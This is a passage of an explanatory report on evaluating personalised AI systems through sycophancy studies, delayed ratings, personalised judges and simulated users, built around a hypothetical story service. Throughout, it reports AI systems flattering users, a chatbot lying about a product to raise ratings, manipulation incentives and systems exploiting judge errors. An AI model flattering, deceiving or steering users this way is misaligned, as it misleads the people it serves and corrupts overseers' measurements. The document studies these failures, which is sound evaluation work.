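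It is less clear whether sycophancy depends on whose profile the model has. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, only 5.5% of sycophantic cases were specific to particular profiles, defined as cases where no more than a quarter of the profiles tested with the same question produced sycophancy. Most cases occurred with most profiles. This seems to conflict with the small effect of mismatched profiles in the Meta study. The results may differ because the Meta researchers wrote each message for one person, so only that person's profile made the claim seem plausible.

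An overseer can test whether Ruth's profile distorts the model's advice by asking the same question with her profile, with another user's profile and with no profile. If the answer without a profile is that Ruth was wrong, but the answer with her profile supports her, the profile is probably distorting the advice. If other users' profiles have the same effect, the developer should look first at the instruction to personalise.

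Some sycophancy is easy to check against records. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes agreement with false facts, agreement with exaggerated values, and agreement with memories the system doesn't hold. If the system agrees with Ruth that the mechanic in last week's story sold the house, a reviewer can look up the story and see that it ended before he decided.

The story about her sister is harder to judge because nobody can say what a fictional sister should have done. These experiments measured sycophancy with claims that somebody could assess independently. Profiles plausibly make fiction more flattering too, but the experiments didn't measure how much.

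### How much people like flattery

In experiments on personal advice, people tend to prefer an AI that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its responses 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

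Many users prefer a sycophantic AI even when they aren't told which AI is sycophantic. In one of five studies that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs in random order. Asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

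However, people don't always want as much flattery as possible. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a baseline AI highest on average for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), above two sycophantic versions. They gave a deliberately objective version 3.76 and 3.73, and rated it lowest for respect. A developer who sees low ratings for an objective model might fix its manner before concluding that users won't accept disagreement.

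Preference data, which developers use for training, also contains less flattery than people often assume. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between responses. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries to study diverse values.

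The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but there were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets also differed in their questions and models, so this difference can't be attributed to the judges alone. But Arena voters judge responses to their own questions, as per-user evaluation requires, and people may be most tempted by validation in that role.

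Replacing users with an automated judge may not help. The Meta researchers asked a language model to write marking schemes for good qualities. The scheme for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. They then trained a small model on 20 schemes chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% after training on schemes that rewarded the opposite qualities.

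### Asking again later

Asking users for a later verdict works best when they have learned something since their first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise customers what to buy. They set the customer's true benefit, or utility, at −1 for buying a product that fails the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

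Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and none is available. A dishonest chatbot says that one of them is 8K, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true. If the price is right, the benefit the customer expects is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest chatbot says that none is suitable, so the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If customers rate the chat before the television arrives, the dishonest chatbot wins because its lie has raised their expectations. If they rate it afterwards, the honest chatbot wins, because the lie did not change the television and the customer who bought it gets −1.

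When Liang and colleagues trained models on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. When they instead showed the judges a simulated outcome before asking for a rating, utility and satisfaction rose together. The judges during training were language models playing customers, but a study with human participants also found improvements in both measures.

Ruth learns little about a story after reading it except whether it stayed with her, and her memory of any story will fade. The service should therefore compare how ratings of personalised and generic stories change over time. Suppose readers first give personalised stories an average of 8 and generic ones 6, and a month later give them 6 and 5.5. Forgetting may explain part of the fall from 8 to 6, but it is less likely to explain on its own why the advantage of personalisation shrank from 2 points to 0.5.

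If readers choose between stories instead, some will change their minds for no particular reason, as participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often did within three days. Random changes should be about equally common in both directions, while regret should move more readers away from the personalised story than towards it.

Suppose 200 readers judge one pair of stories each, and 130 choose the personalised story. A month later, 42 of them have switched to the generic story and 22 readers have switched the other way, so 110 now choose the personalised one. If the 64 changes were random, about 32 would go each way, with a standard error of √64/2 = 4. The 42 switches to the generic story are 2.5 standard errors above 32, and a gap that large in either direction would happen by chance about once in 80 tests.

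The service can also compare approval during a session with a later choice between new stories. A few weeks after Owen has approved several cliffhangers, it shows him two unlabelled openings, one from the version that writes cliffhangers and one from a version that doesn't, and asks which he would like to continue. Because the stories are new, he has no earlier answer to repeat, and he chooses before a cliffhanger can influence him. If he has already cancelled his subscription, he won't see the offer, so the service should ask former subscribers too.

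A later choice won't necessarily expose flattery. A year from now, Ruth might again choose the heroine with the unreasonable sister, especially if the story helped persuade her not to make up with her own sister.

### Tracking a change of taste

Ibrahim and colleagues provide a useful example of how to measure gradual effects. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed a personal topic with it every other day and answered questions after each session, each week and at the end.

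Users rated the sycophantic AI highly after each session and felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But they reported lower satisfaction with their social lives than people who used the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Ratings of the AI alone would not have shown this difference. The difference was small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

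This study shows that an AI can change what people compare it with, but it didn't test whether people come to prefer whatever a generator finds easy to produce. Williams and colleagues cite research which found that training recommender systems for user feedback can create incentives to influence users. They expected manipulation to grow as training methods became able to plan over longer conversations, but their own attempts at such training were too unstable to show this. A long-term shift in taste towards outputs that are easy to generate is therefore a plausible risk, but there is little direct evidence for it.

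To check whether readers' tastes have changed, the service could keep a fixed bank of story pairs, each with a slow story and a brisk one. Every few months, readers would judge pairs from the bank that they hadn't seen before. Because the bank stays the same, a change in Ruth's choices couldn't be due to a change in the stories. But if she judges 20 pairs and chooses the slow story 80% of the time, the result has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so only a large change in her taste would be clear.

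Groups give a more precise answer, and a comparison group shows how much taste would have changed anyway. Suppose the service randomly keeps some willing subscribers on last year's version. At the start, both groups choose the slow story 80% of the time. A year later, readers on the old version choose it 77% of the time and everyone else 65%, so the newer version probably caused about 12 points of the 15-point drop.

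Readers might still be glad of this change, since good books also alter people's tastes. The service should check whether readers' tastes are moving towards its generic output. If they are, and such stories are also easier for the model to generate, the service may be training its readers to expect less.

### Reading the sessions users liked most

A user's verdict may not reveal flattery or targeted harm, so someone else has to look for them. Outsiders can't say whether Ruth should have liked a story, but they can notice that a character gives dangerous medical advice, that every story takes her side against her sister, or that she has started asking the service whether to speak to her sister.

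Reviewers should focus on highly approved sessions, because complaints already draw attention to the ones users dislike. They should also read some ordinary sessions for comparison, without knowing which kind they are reading. If they flag 12 of 200 highly approved sessions and 3 of 200 ordinary ones, users are approving of the wrong things, and the developer should stop training on their approval until somebody finds out why.

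The readers need to know what the system did as well as what it told the user. Anyone who read only the conversation in the failed-booking experiment would have seen a helpful assistant and a satisfied customer. Automated readers can miss problems too. The language models that Williams and colleagues used as judges detected open encouragement of harm but often failed to detect subtler steering.

Reading private sessions also intrudes on users' privacy. Sharma and colleagues reduced this intrusion by working from automated summaries of groups of conversations, and viewed no one's data without permission. A service could use such summaries to find suspicious patterns, then ask the users concerned whether a person may read the original conversations.

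### The objection that this is paternalistic

If Ruth is an adult and happy with her stories, it may seem arrogant for an auditor to tell her she shouldn't be. This objection is especially awkward for personalised systems, whose developers gave up the shared standard because other people's taste was a poor guide to hers. An auditor who overrules her approval could reimpose that standard while claiming to serve her true interests.

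Sharma and colleagues regard values as personal and argue that an AI which substitutes its own judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, even when well-intentioned. They don't think deferring is always harmful, and they admit that the high approval they found might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Jain and colleagues likewise warn that removing all sycophancy could destroy forms of personalisation and empathy that people value.

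One reply is that a delayed question doesn't overrule anyone, because it compares Owen's opinion at midnight with his own opinion a month later. The later opinion may still be wrong, since people also regret things that were good for them, but a service that trains only on the midnight opinion has already chosen it over the later one.

People's general wishes may also differ from what they choose in the moment. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they wanted when seeking advice. They valued emotional support and recognition much more from people close to them than from AI, yet in the later experiment, a majority chose the AI that provided both. The participants were different, so the results don't prove that anyone contradicted themselves, but a service could ask the same users both questions.

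Some responses that users approve of also affect other people. When a sycophantic AI makes somebody less willing to apologise, the other person in the quarrel is harmed too, but doesn't rate the conversation. Universal requirements also still apply, so a false medical claim is a fault however much Ruth enjoys it.

Letting users choose a style is another possible answer. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. If Ruth asks for a story in which she wins the argument, the service should normally write it, as a friend might. It has much less excuse for writing one if it has only inferred from her ratings that she enjoys winning.

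The objection is hardest to answer when a user's taste has changed. Ruth may be happy with brisk stories, with no regrets and no harm to anyone, and an auditor would then have no good reason to call her old taste the real one. The service can still show her how her choices have changed, send her an open-ended story like the ones she used to love, and let her decide whether she wants more.

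## Predicting a user's judgement with a model

A personalised judge is a model that predicts how one particular user would rate or rank given outputs. A developer can use it to test a new version of a system before anyone reads that version's outputs. If a story takes ten minutes to read, a blind test with 200 pairs needs about 67 hours of reading, and a developer may want a new test every week. A personalised judge assesses only finished outputs, whereas a simulated user acts out a whole interaction.

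Developers build these judges in three main ways. They train a predictor on the user's past ratings, give a language model a description of the user, or give it marking criteria written for that user. Some developers have not checked their judge's verdicts against the users' own.

### Learning from a user's ratings

Maerten and colleagues released PAMELA, a dataset and a personalised judge for images, in April 2026. They generated 5,077 images with two recent models, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 200 people rated the images on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Fifteen people rated each image, for a total of about 70,000 ratings, and the average person rated 365 images.

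The judge predicts a rating in four steps:

1. An existing network, SigLIP2, turns the image and its prompt into vectors.
2. A language model does the same for two written descriptions, one of the image's content, style and emotion, and one of the user's age, gender and other personal details.
3. The judge looks up a further vector for this user, which it learned from their ratings during training. This vector can capture tastes that age and gender don't explain.
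4. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, combines all the vectors into a predicted rating.

Maerten and colleagues trained the user vectors and the combining network to minimise the squared difference between predicted and real ratings. They left the two existing models unchanged and added older datasets of rated artworks and photographs to the training data.

A new user has no learned vector, so the judge builds one from 15 of their ratings. It averages the vectors of the images they rated, giving more weight to those they liked, and finds the five training users whose averages are most similar. It then blends those five users' learned vectors. The prediction for a new user therefore depends on the tastes of five other people, and the blended vector is a poor fit for someone whose taste is unlike that of anyone in the training data.

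For 27 new users, the judge picked the image the user had rated higher in 66.31% of pairs. HPSv3, the best non-personalised model in the comparison, did so in 64.27%. The gap is small partly because people often prefer the same image, so a judge can do fairly well without any information about the user.

To isolate taste, Maerten and colleagues looked at pairs of images on which two users had opposite preferences. A judge that gives each image the same score for every user is right about one of them and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is 50%. PAMELA's judge was right 61.44% of the time for users it knew from training and 55.23% for new ones. The figure for new users is less certain than 13,000 comparisons would normally make it, because they come from so few people.

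Another experiment casts doubt on the blended vectors used for new users. Maerten and colleagues retrained the judge without any user vectors and averaged its accuracy over all three datasets. Accuracy fell from 73.11% to 71.15% for known users but rose from 70.57% to 71.91% for new users, so the vectors had helped with known users and made predictions slightly worse for new ones. The researchers suspect that the judge relies more on demographic details when it has no user vector. That is a risk for an overseer, because a judge that infers Ruth's taste from her age would reward stereotyped stories.

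More ratings didn't reliably help either. With five ratings from each new user, accuracy on the PAMELA images was 63.69%, lower than HPSv3's. It peaked with 15 ratings and fell to 65.09% with 25. The researchers compared these settings on the test users, so the peak accuracy may be slightly too high.

Stories would be harder to learn from than images because people can rate an image in seconds. A subscriber to the hypothetical story service who rated one story a day would supply 365 ratings in a year. Most subscribers would probably resemble PAMELA's new users more than its known ones.

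### How a weak judge hides a real difference

Suppose the story service uses a judge to compare personalised stories with generic ones. Let w be the true win rate, the share of pairs in which readers would choose the personalised story, and let a be the probability that the judge is right. The judge picks the personalised story when the reader prefers it and the judge is right, or when the reader prefers the generic story and the judge is wrong:

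apparent win rate = aw + (1 − a)(1 − w)

If w is 60% and a is 0.5523, the apparent win rate is 0.331 + 0.179, or about 51%. The same formula can be written as

apparent win rate − 0.5 = (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

With this judge, 2a − 1 is only about 0.105, so nearly nine-tenths of the readers' preference disappears from the result.

A smaller difference takes more pairs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the service needs about

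n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

pairs, where p is the win rate that the test observes.

| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy | A true 60% appears as | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readers themselves | 100% | 60% | 196 |
| A judge with 80% accuracy | 80% | 56% | 545 |
| PAMELA, new users, all pairs | 66.31% | 53.3% | 1,840 |
| PAMELA, known users who disagree | 61.44% | 52.3% | 3,750 |
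| PAMELA, new users who disagree | 55.23% | 51.0% | 17,900 |

The last two rows matter most for personalisation, since a judge needs to know the reader only where readers differ.

These figures assume that each recorded verdict is the reader's real preference, which understates the judge's accuracy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, the rate expected if they picked their usual favourite 80% of the time. If PAMELA's ratings were equally noisy, even a perfect judge would match only 80% of them, and one that matched 55.23% would identify the usual favourite about 59% of the time. If the personalised story were the usual favourite in 60% of pairs, the service would need about 6,500 verdicts from the judge or 545 from readers. Each reader's verdict would be worth about 12 of the judge's, compared with about 91 in the table.

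Model verdicts are cheap, so a service could simply collect 17,900 of them. The greater danger is that the calculation assumes the judge's errors do not depend on which system made the output. Suppose instead that the judge is drawn to stories containing details from the profile. It picks the personalised story 65% of the time when the reader prefers it, and 55% of the time when the reader prefers the generic one. If readers actually prefer the generic story in 60% of pairs, the judge will report that the personalised story wins

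0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.59

or 59% of the time. Collecting more pairs would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

This bias is likely when the judge and the generator use the same profile, because the judge will approve stories based on the profile's mistakes, such as Ruth's supposed love of sea battles. A tester can check for the bias by collecting some readers' own verdicts and measuring the judge's accuracy separately for pairs where the reader chose the personalised story and pairs where the reader chose the generic one.

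### Giving a language model a persona

Instead of training a predictor, a developer can describe the user to a language model and ask which output that person would prefer. Researchers were already using such judges when Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, compared the judges' choices with what the users themselves had said. They gave several models a question, two possible answers and a persona, which could include demographic details, personality traits or the person's self-description.

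GPT-4, the best of the models, agreed with the users 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets. It scored 94.6% on one of them, a set of Reddit posts in which one answer openly reflected the persona and the other didn't. Dong and colleagues consider that task closer to following instructions than to personalisation. On the other three datasets, GPT-4 averaged about 65%, with 72.8% for choices between chatbot answers, 63.5% for survey opinions and 59.1% for reactions to distressing news articles.

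Dong and colleagues blame much of this on persona sparsity, their term for descriptions that leave out the information needed to predict a person's answer. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, is little help in predicting what they like to drink. Human judges had the same difficulty. When three strangers read each persona and predicted the person's answers to 300 survey questions, their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

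GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may draw better inferences from the same description. But if Ruth's persona includes only that she is 61, lives in Leeds and has a degree, no model can tell from it that she likes stories with unresolved endings.

### What abstention does to coverage

Dong and colleagues' remedy was to let the judge admit that it didn't know. They asked each model to state its certainty from 1 to 100 and counted scores of 80 or more as confident. GPT-4 was much more accurate on those cases, but there were few of them:

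| Type of question | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when confident | Confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between chatbot answers | 72.8% | 90% | 120 of 991 |
| Survey opinions | 63.5% | 80% | 480 of 3,015 |
| Reactions to news articles | 59.1% | 100% | 4 of 506 |

Not every model is more accurate when it is confident. GPT-3.5's answers to the survey questions were 56.8% accurate when it was confident and 57.8% accurate when it wasn't.

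Abstaining can also increase the number of pairs a service has to generate. If the story service had a judge that performed as GPT-4 did on the survey questions, it would need about 540 confident verdicts to detect a true win rate of 60%. The judge would be confident about only 16% of pairs, so the service would have to generate about 3,400 pairs. If it used every verdict, at 63.5% accuracy, it would need about 2,700.

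The cases where the judge is confident may also differ from the rest. Suppose the judge is confident about 16% of readers, who have long, clear profiles and choose the personalised story 75% of the time. The other 84% have thin or muddled profiles and choose it 45% of the time. The true win rate is just under 50%. If the judge were right in every confident case, an estimate based only on those cases would be 75%, because it would exclude the readers for whom personalisation works less well.

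Some of the judge's confidence may not depend on the user. For the chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues removed everything from the persona except the person's religion. GPT-4 was still confident about 92 cases, down from 120, and right about 88% of them. The researchers explain that one of the two answers was often so much better that the persona didn't matter. With the survey questions, where quality doesn't help predict the user's choice, confident cases fell from 480 to 10.

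A service that lets its judge model abstain should report the share of pairs the model judged for each group of readers, and ask readers to judge a sample of the remaining pairs themselves.

### Writing a rubric for each user

A rubric is a list of marking criteria. Giving the judge one for each user makes the reasons for a score visible, and lets the user correct them. Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *PREF*, have a language model write the rubric and apply it in three steps. If Ruth asked for a story about a night ferry, the steps might go like this:

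1. **Coverage.** The model lists what any good answer should have, without considering the user. For Ruth's request, this could include a coherent plot, a believable ferry and clear prose.
2. **Preference.** The model reorders the list to suit the user's profile and adds anything missing. It might move imagery to the top and add "no hospital scenes".
3. **Scoring.** The model marks the story against the finished rubric.

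With GPT-4.1 Mini, the first step produced 1,986 criteria for 200 questions. The second added only 153, about a quarter of which were things to avoid, so most of the personalisation came from reordering criteria. Fu and colleagues intend that a good match with the user never excuses a factual error, which is consistent with the case for keeping universal requirements separate from taste.

Fu and colleagues tested PREF on 200 questions from PrefEval, a benchmark that pairs each question with a user preference and four answers, only one of them suitable. In one example, a user who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish. PREF picked the right answer 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the language model, while guessing would give 25%. A one-sentence reminder to consider the preference already achieved 84% to 91% with the three models for which they give a comparison.

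These scores are high because the benchmark supplies the one preference that matters and labels an answer correct if it respects that preference. If the preference is to avoid fish, the judge has to notice that sushi contains fish, but not work out which of two fishless dishes the person would enjoy more. The labels also don't include the person's own judgement of the answers.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma et al., April 2026) suggests that finding the right criteria is harder than applying them. In each of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs of answers, only one meets the user's criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the answers, was the best judge of them. Without information about the user, it was right at most 75.94% of the time. When given the criteria, it was right 97.78% to 99.09% of the time, depending on the subject.

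A real service would have the user's history but not the user's criteria. Ma and colleagues found that adding users' past questions directly to the prompt made general-purpose judges less accurate than giving them no profile. They then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of criteria. Judges given this list regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than judges with no profile, but they were still much less accurate than judges given the true criteria.

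The accuracy of nearly 99% also measures only how well the judge recognised which answer followed the criteria. Five annotators checked Ma and colleagues' pairs against those criteria, but the users never chose between the answers. Real choices follow criteria less neatly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even criteria drawn from people's own choices barely helped the language model, because it lacked information about how much each one mattered.

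A judge that scores well on the benchmark may not be useful either. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their benchmark scores, then by how well each picked the best of 16 drafts. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

The rubric can also come from what people do. The benchmark *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, August 2026) uses 12-week activity logs for 150 synthetic users, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. The logs are based on anonymised records from a commercial service. For each of 300 requests, a language model first writes a generic answer, then identifies which parts of the log could improve it and turns them into a rubric. GPT-5.1 compares a personalised answer with the generic one, with neither labelled,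 and scores how much of the relevant evidence each uses and how well.

Among 19 models, Gemini Flash did best with the full logs, scoring 3.90 out of 5. When the models received only the relevant records, Kimi-K2.6 did best, scoring 4.07. These scores measure the use of evidence, not whether the user likes the answer. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* slightly preferred answers that didn't draw on memories about them, so a rubric that rewards using the records could easily have favoured the answers they rejected.

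Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score privacy separately, including whether an answer cited precise times and places or drew conclusions about the user's personality. Gemini Flash was one of four models that personalised strongly but protected privacy poorly. Six models did reasonably well on both, so the two goals don't have to conflict. However, the study had no real users who could say when an answer became intrusive.

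### Whose agreement to measure

Researchers often validate a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. This makes sense in ordinary evaluation, because any trained rater can apply the shared standard. It is a mistake for a personalised judge unless the raters are the users themselves, and the mistake is easy to miss because the reported agreement can be high.

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) summarised public posts from the social network Bluesky into 826 user profiles and used them to train several models. They tested the models on URS Bench, a set of real requests, including ones for advice and creative ideas. Their judge, the language model GPT-OSS-120B, received a user profile with each answer and scored the answer out of 10. Training raised one small model's average score from 5.59 to 7.27.

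Li and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable because its scores align closely with human ratings. But they also describe the profiles as generalised types that don't correspond to identifiable people, so no rater could have been the person in the profile. The agreement shows only that the judge and the raters interpret a profile similarly. The person whose posts produced the profile might not agree with them. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had also written the profiles and the training answers, so it may have favoured models that had learned to write as it does.

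Zhang and colleagues' check on LUNAR has the same limit. Three annotators scored 40 answers, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their personalisation rankings 76.6% of the time. The users were synthetic, so they could not score the answers themselves.

Dong and colleagues' experiment with strangers shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge agrees with the majority of a panel 90% of the time, and the majority is right about the user 63.3% of the time, as it was for the survey questions. If the judge's departures from the majority are unrelated to whether the majority is right, the judge will be right about the user

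0.633 × 0.9 + 0.367 × 0.1 ≈ 0.61

or 61% of the time. Even if it departed from the majority only when the majority was wrong, it couldn't exceed about 73%. A developer who reported only the 90% would make a mediocre judge look excellent.

To check the judge, the tester should compare its predictions with verdicts that users gave on their own outputs and that were not used to build it. The tester should report accuracy separately for new users and run a profile swap on the judge itself. If the judge predicts Ruth's choices correctly 66% of the time with her profile and 65% with Owen's, it is mostly judging general quality. If users have all rated some of the same outputs, as in PAMELA, the tester can also report accuracy on the pairs they disagree about. To do this, the story service would need to show some readers the same stories.

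The check against people's own choices also has to be repeated after a developer uses the judge to improve the system, since the system may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Maerten and colleagues saw this with two non-personalised judges, which they used to optimise prompts for an image generator. Their published ratings imply that people would choose the images optimised for HPSv3 over the originals only about 42% of the time, and those optimised for the other judge, Q-Align, about 37% of the time. People did prefer the images optimised with PAMELA's own judge to the originals, so a judge with modest accuracy can still help improve a system.

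## Testing with simulated users

A personalised judge can't show how a service will treat Ruth after she has used it for a year. A tester can find that out with a simulated user, a model or script that plays a user with a given profile and interacts with the system under test. In the invented story service, a simulated reader would ask for a story, rate it and ask for another, and the service would update its profile of the reader after each rating.

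Simulated users make it practical to look for failures that need a long history, such as a threat that the service writes only for an account with two years of violent revenge stories. If the service takes a minute to write a story, a simulated reader can build up a history of 200 in under three and a half hours. A tester can also try dangerous profiles, such as a reader who is planning to hurt a neighbour, without exposing anyone to the results. Williams and colleagues could study harm aimed at 2% of users without hurting anybody because all their users were simulated.

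### Building a simulated user

The simplest simulated user is a language model with a short demographic prompt, such as "You are a 61-year-old woman from Leeds". In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that a prompt like this fits many different people, so the model has to fill in the rest. A life story, which might cover a reader's childhood, work and favourite books in a page or more, leaves less to fill in. Lin and colleagues cite research in which such stories helped models reproduce the variety of a real population.

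Testers can also base simulated users on real behaviour. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, took months of anonymised activity from a shopping site and had a language model turn each record into a profile with habits, interests and inferred demographics. The simulated shoppers reasoned generically when their records held fewer than about 20 purchases. The inferred demographics may also be wrong, since nobody checked them with the shoppers.

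PersonalLLM, the benchmark by Zollo and colleagues, takes a different approach and builds its users from existing reward models. A tester can create a user u by giving each reward model a weight:

r(u, x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y)

Suppose one reward model gives the shed story 8 and another gives it 3. A simulated user who weights them 0.9 and 0.1 would give it 7.5, and one who weights them 0.2 and 0.8 would give it 4. Zollo and colleagues used reward models because persona prompts had produced preferences more uniform than people's. These simulated users can score thousands of stories for little money, but they can't hold a conversation or have a taste that is missing from all the reward models.

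Whichever method the tester uses, the simulated reader's real tastes must be separate from the profile the service holds. Otherwise the simulated reader will share the profile's mistakes, as a personalised judge can. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) make a similar separation in *SimulatorArena* by giving the simulated user information that the assistant lacks and has to learn through the conversation, as it would with a real person.

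### Running the sessions and scoring them

A test of the story service could go like this:

1. The tester writes down a reader's tastes and circumstances, then opens an account that contains only what a new subscriber would enter.
2. The simulated reader requests and rates stories over 50 sessions, and the service updates its profile as usual.
3. After every ten sessions, the tester copies the account and sends the copy a fixed set of requests, to find out when the service's behaviour changes.
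4. The tester repeats the whole run several times, because both the reader and the service choose words partly at random.

The tester can then repeat the test with a reader who differs in only one respect. Zhu, Hou and colleagues did this for a car assistant in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026). They made two versions of each of 50 simulated drivers, one who volunteered travel preferences and one who gave them only when asked. When drivers wanted to cancel a stop, the assistant satisfied their preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often if they volunteered them, depending on which of three models played the drivers. This suggests that the assistant should ask more questions, and the developer can then test that change with real drivers.

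Only some scores depend on the simulated user's opinion. *PersonaEval* by Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) collects these opinions through a form, which the simulated user fills in after a conversation of up to eight turns. The form covers whether the application met the goal, respected the user's constraints and matched their preferences. In a test of a chatbot that recommended beauty products, simulated nail professionals gave lower ratings than simulated users with ordinary skincare needs, because the professionals often wanted trade suppliers or detailed ingredient lists. The researchers have not yet calibrated these ratings against real users.

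For the story service, a reviewer could instead search the transcripts for hospital scenes that appear after the simulated reader asked for none. Scoring the service this way doesn't require trusting the simulated reader's taste.

None of these studies followed simulated users through months of use, and Dou and colleagues list being restricted to single sessions as a limitation of their work. Simulated users could plausibly help find failures that develop slowly, but this is mostly untested.

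### What can go wrong

Simulated users can be poor substitutes for real users in several ways. They may judge the system's output differently. As a group, they may be more alike than real users, or more sharply divided. They may write and act differently, which can change how the system responds. A simulated user may also behave like a different person when the tester switches to another version of the system, which makes the comparison between versions invalid even if each session looks realistic.

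Earlier evidence gives some reason for caution about simulated users. Compared with 800 real accounts, Wang and colleagues' scripted profiles made answers more varied with some kinds of script and less varied with others. Judges prompted with a persona also often mispredicted what the person behind it would choose.

### A different person in each condition

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that simulated experiments only appear to improve on ordinary ones. An ordinary experiment randomly assigns people to one of two versions of a product, so the two groups are alike on average. A simulated experiment appears even better because the same persona can try both versions.

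Language models learn from text in which people's circumstances and characters are correlated. Suppose a simulated user, specified only by age and sex, talks to a health coach. If the coach uses technical terms, the model may respond as a serious athlete would. If the coach speaks generally, it may respond as someone who rarely exercises. A simulated user's past, unlike a real person's, can therefore depend on which coach they meet, because the model generates that past during the conversation.

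Let L be the stated persona, a the version being tested, and x everything the persona leaves out. An experiment with real people measures

Σₓ P(x | L) × (average response of person x to version a)

while a simulated experiment measures

Σₓ P(x | L, a) × (average response of person x to version a).

The second sum lets the mix of people depend on the version. Some invented numbers show how this could mislead the story service when it compares a slow version with a brisk one:

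| | Slow version | Brisk version |
|---|---|---|
| Mark from a reader of literary fiction | 8 | 5 |
| Mark from a reader of thrillers | 3 | 7 |
| Average if half the readers are literary | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of literary readers after drift | 70% | 30% |
| Average after drift | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Real readers would prefer the brisk version by half a point, but the simulation rates the slow one slightly higher. It also overrates both versions, because each creates readers who suit it.

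To detect the drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people about things the test shouldn't change, such as their race. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. For each persona, the distance between the answers in the two conditions is

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 2)|

where TVD stands for total variation distance and z runs over the possible answers. If the service asked its simulated readers what they had mostly read before subscribing, the shares of 70% and 30% would give a distance of 0.4.

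The researchers ran this check in a survey and in conversations. In the survey, the simulated person read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a question about illegal immigration. In the conversations, a recommendation agent praised or criticised a book or film for several turns, and the simulated person said how likely they were to read or watch it. The negative controls included race, citizenship, political party and, in the conversations, whether the person had already heard of the book or film. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch so one answer couldn't influence another.

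The researchers tested six models. Five played 100 personas each, with 30 trials per persona under both conditions, while Gemini 3 Flash played only 10 personas with five trials each. Before correction, the negative controls differed substantially between conditions across models and datasets. The main exceptions were the two models they considered weakest, which showed little drift in conversations about films. A model that is better at inferring a person from context may therefore drift more.

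Some distance appears by chance even when nobody has drifted. With 30 trials per condition and a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the average distance would be about 0.10. A tester should therefore also run the same version twice and compare the distances. Race is a cleaner control than political ideology, because a persuasive statement could conceivably shift a real person's ideology a little.

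Lin and colleagues reduced the drift by fixing more of the persona in advance. They asked the simulated person a question under both conditions, chose one of the answers at random, added it to the persona and ran both conditions again. Questions about the subject of the test often helped. General details such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse at first, and one model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved little in conversations whatever they added. The estimated effects changed over the early rounds and then settled, but without real participants for comparison, the study can't show that they settled on the right values.

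A model simulating Ruth would have to guess less from her 200 ratings than from her age and sex, but it would still have to guess some things. The story service should check for drift whenever it compares versions in separate sessions.

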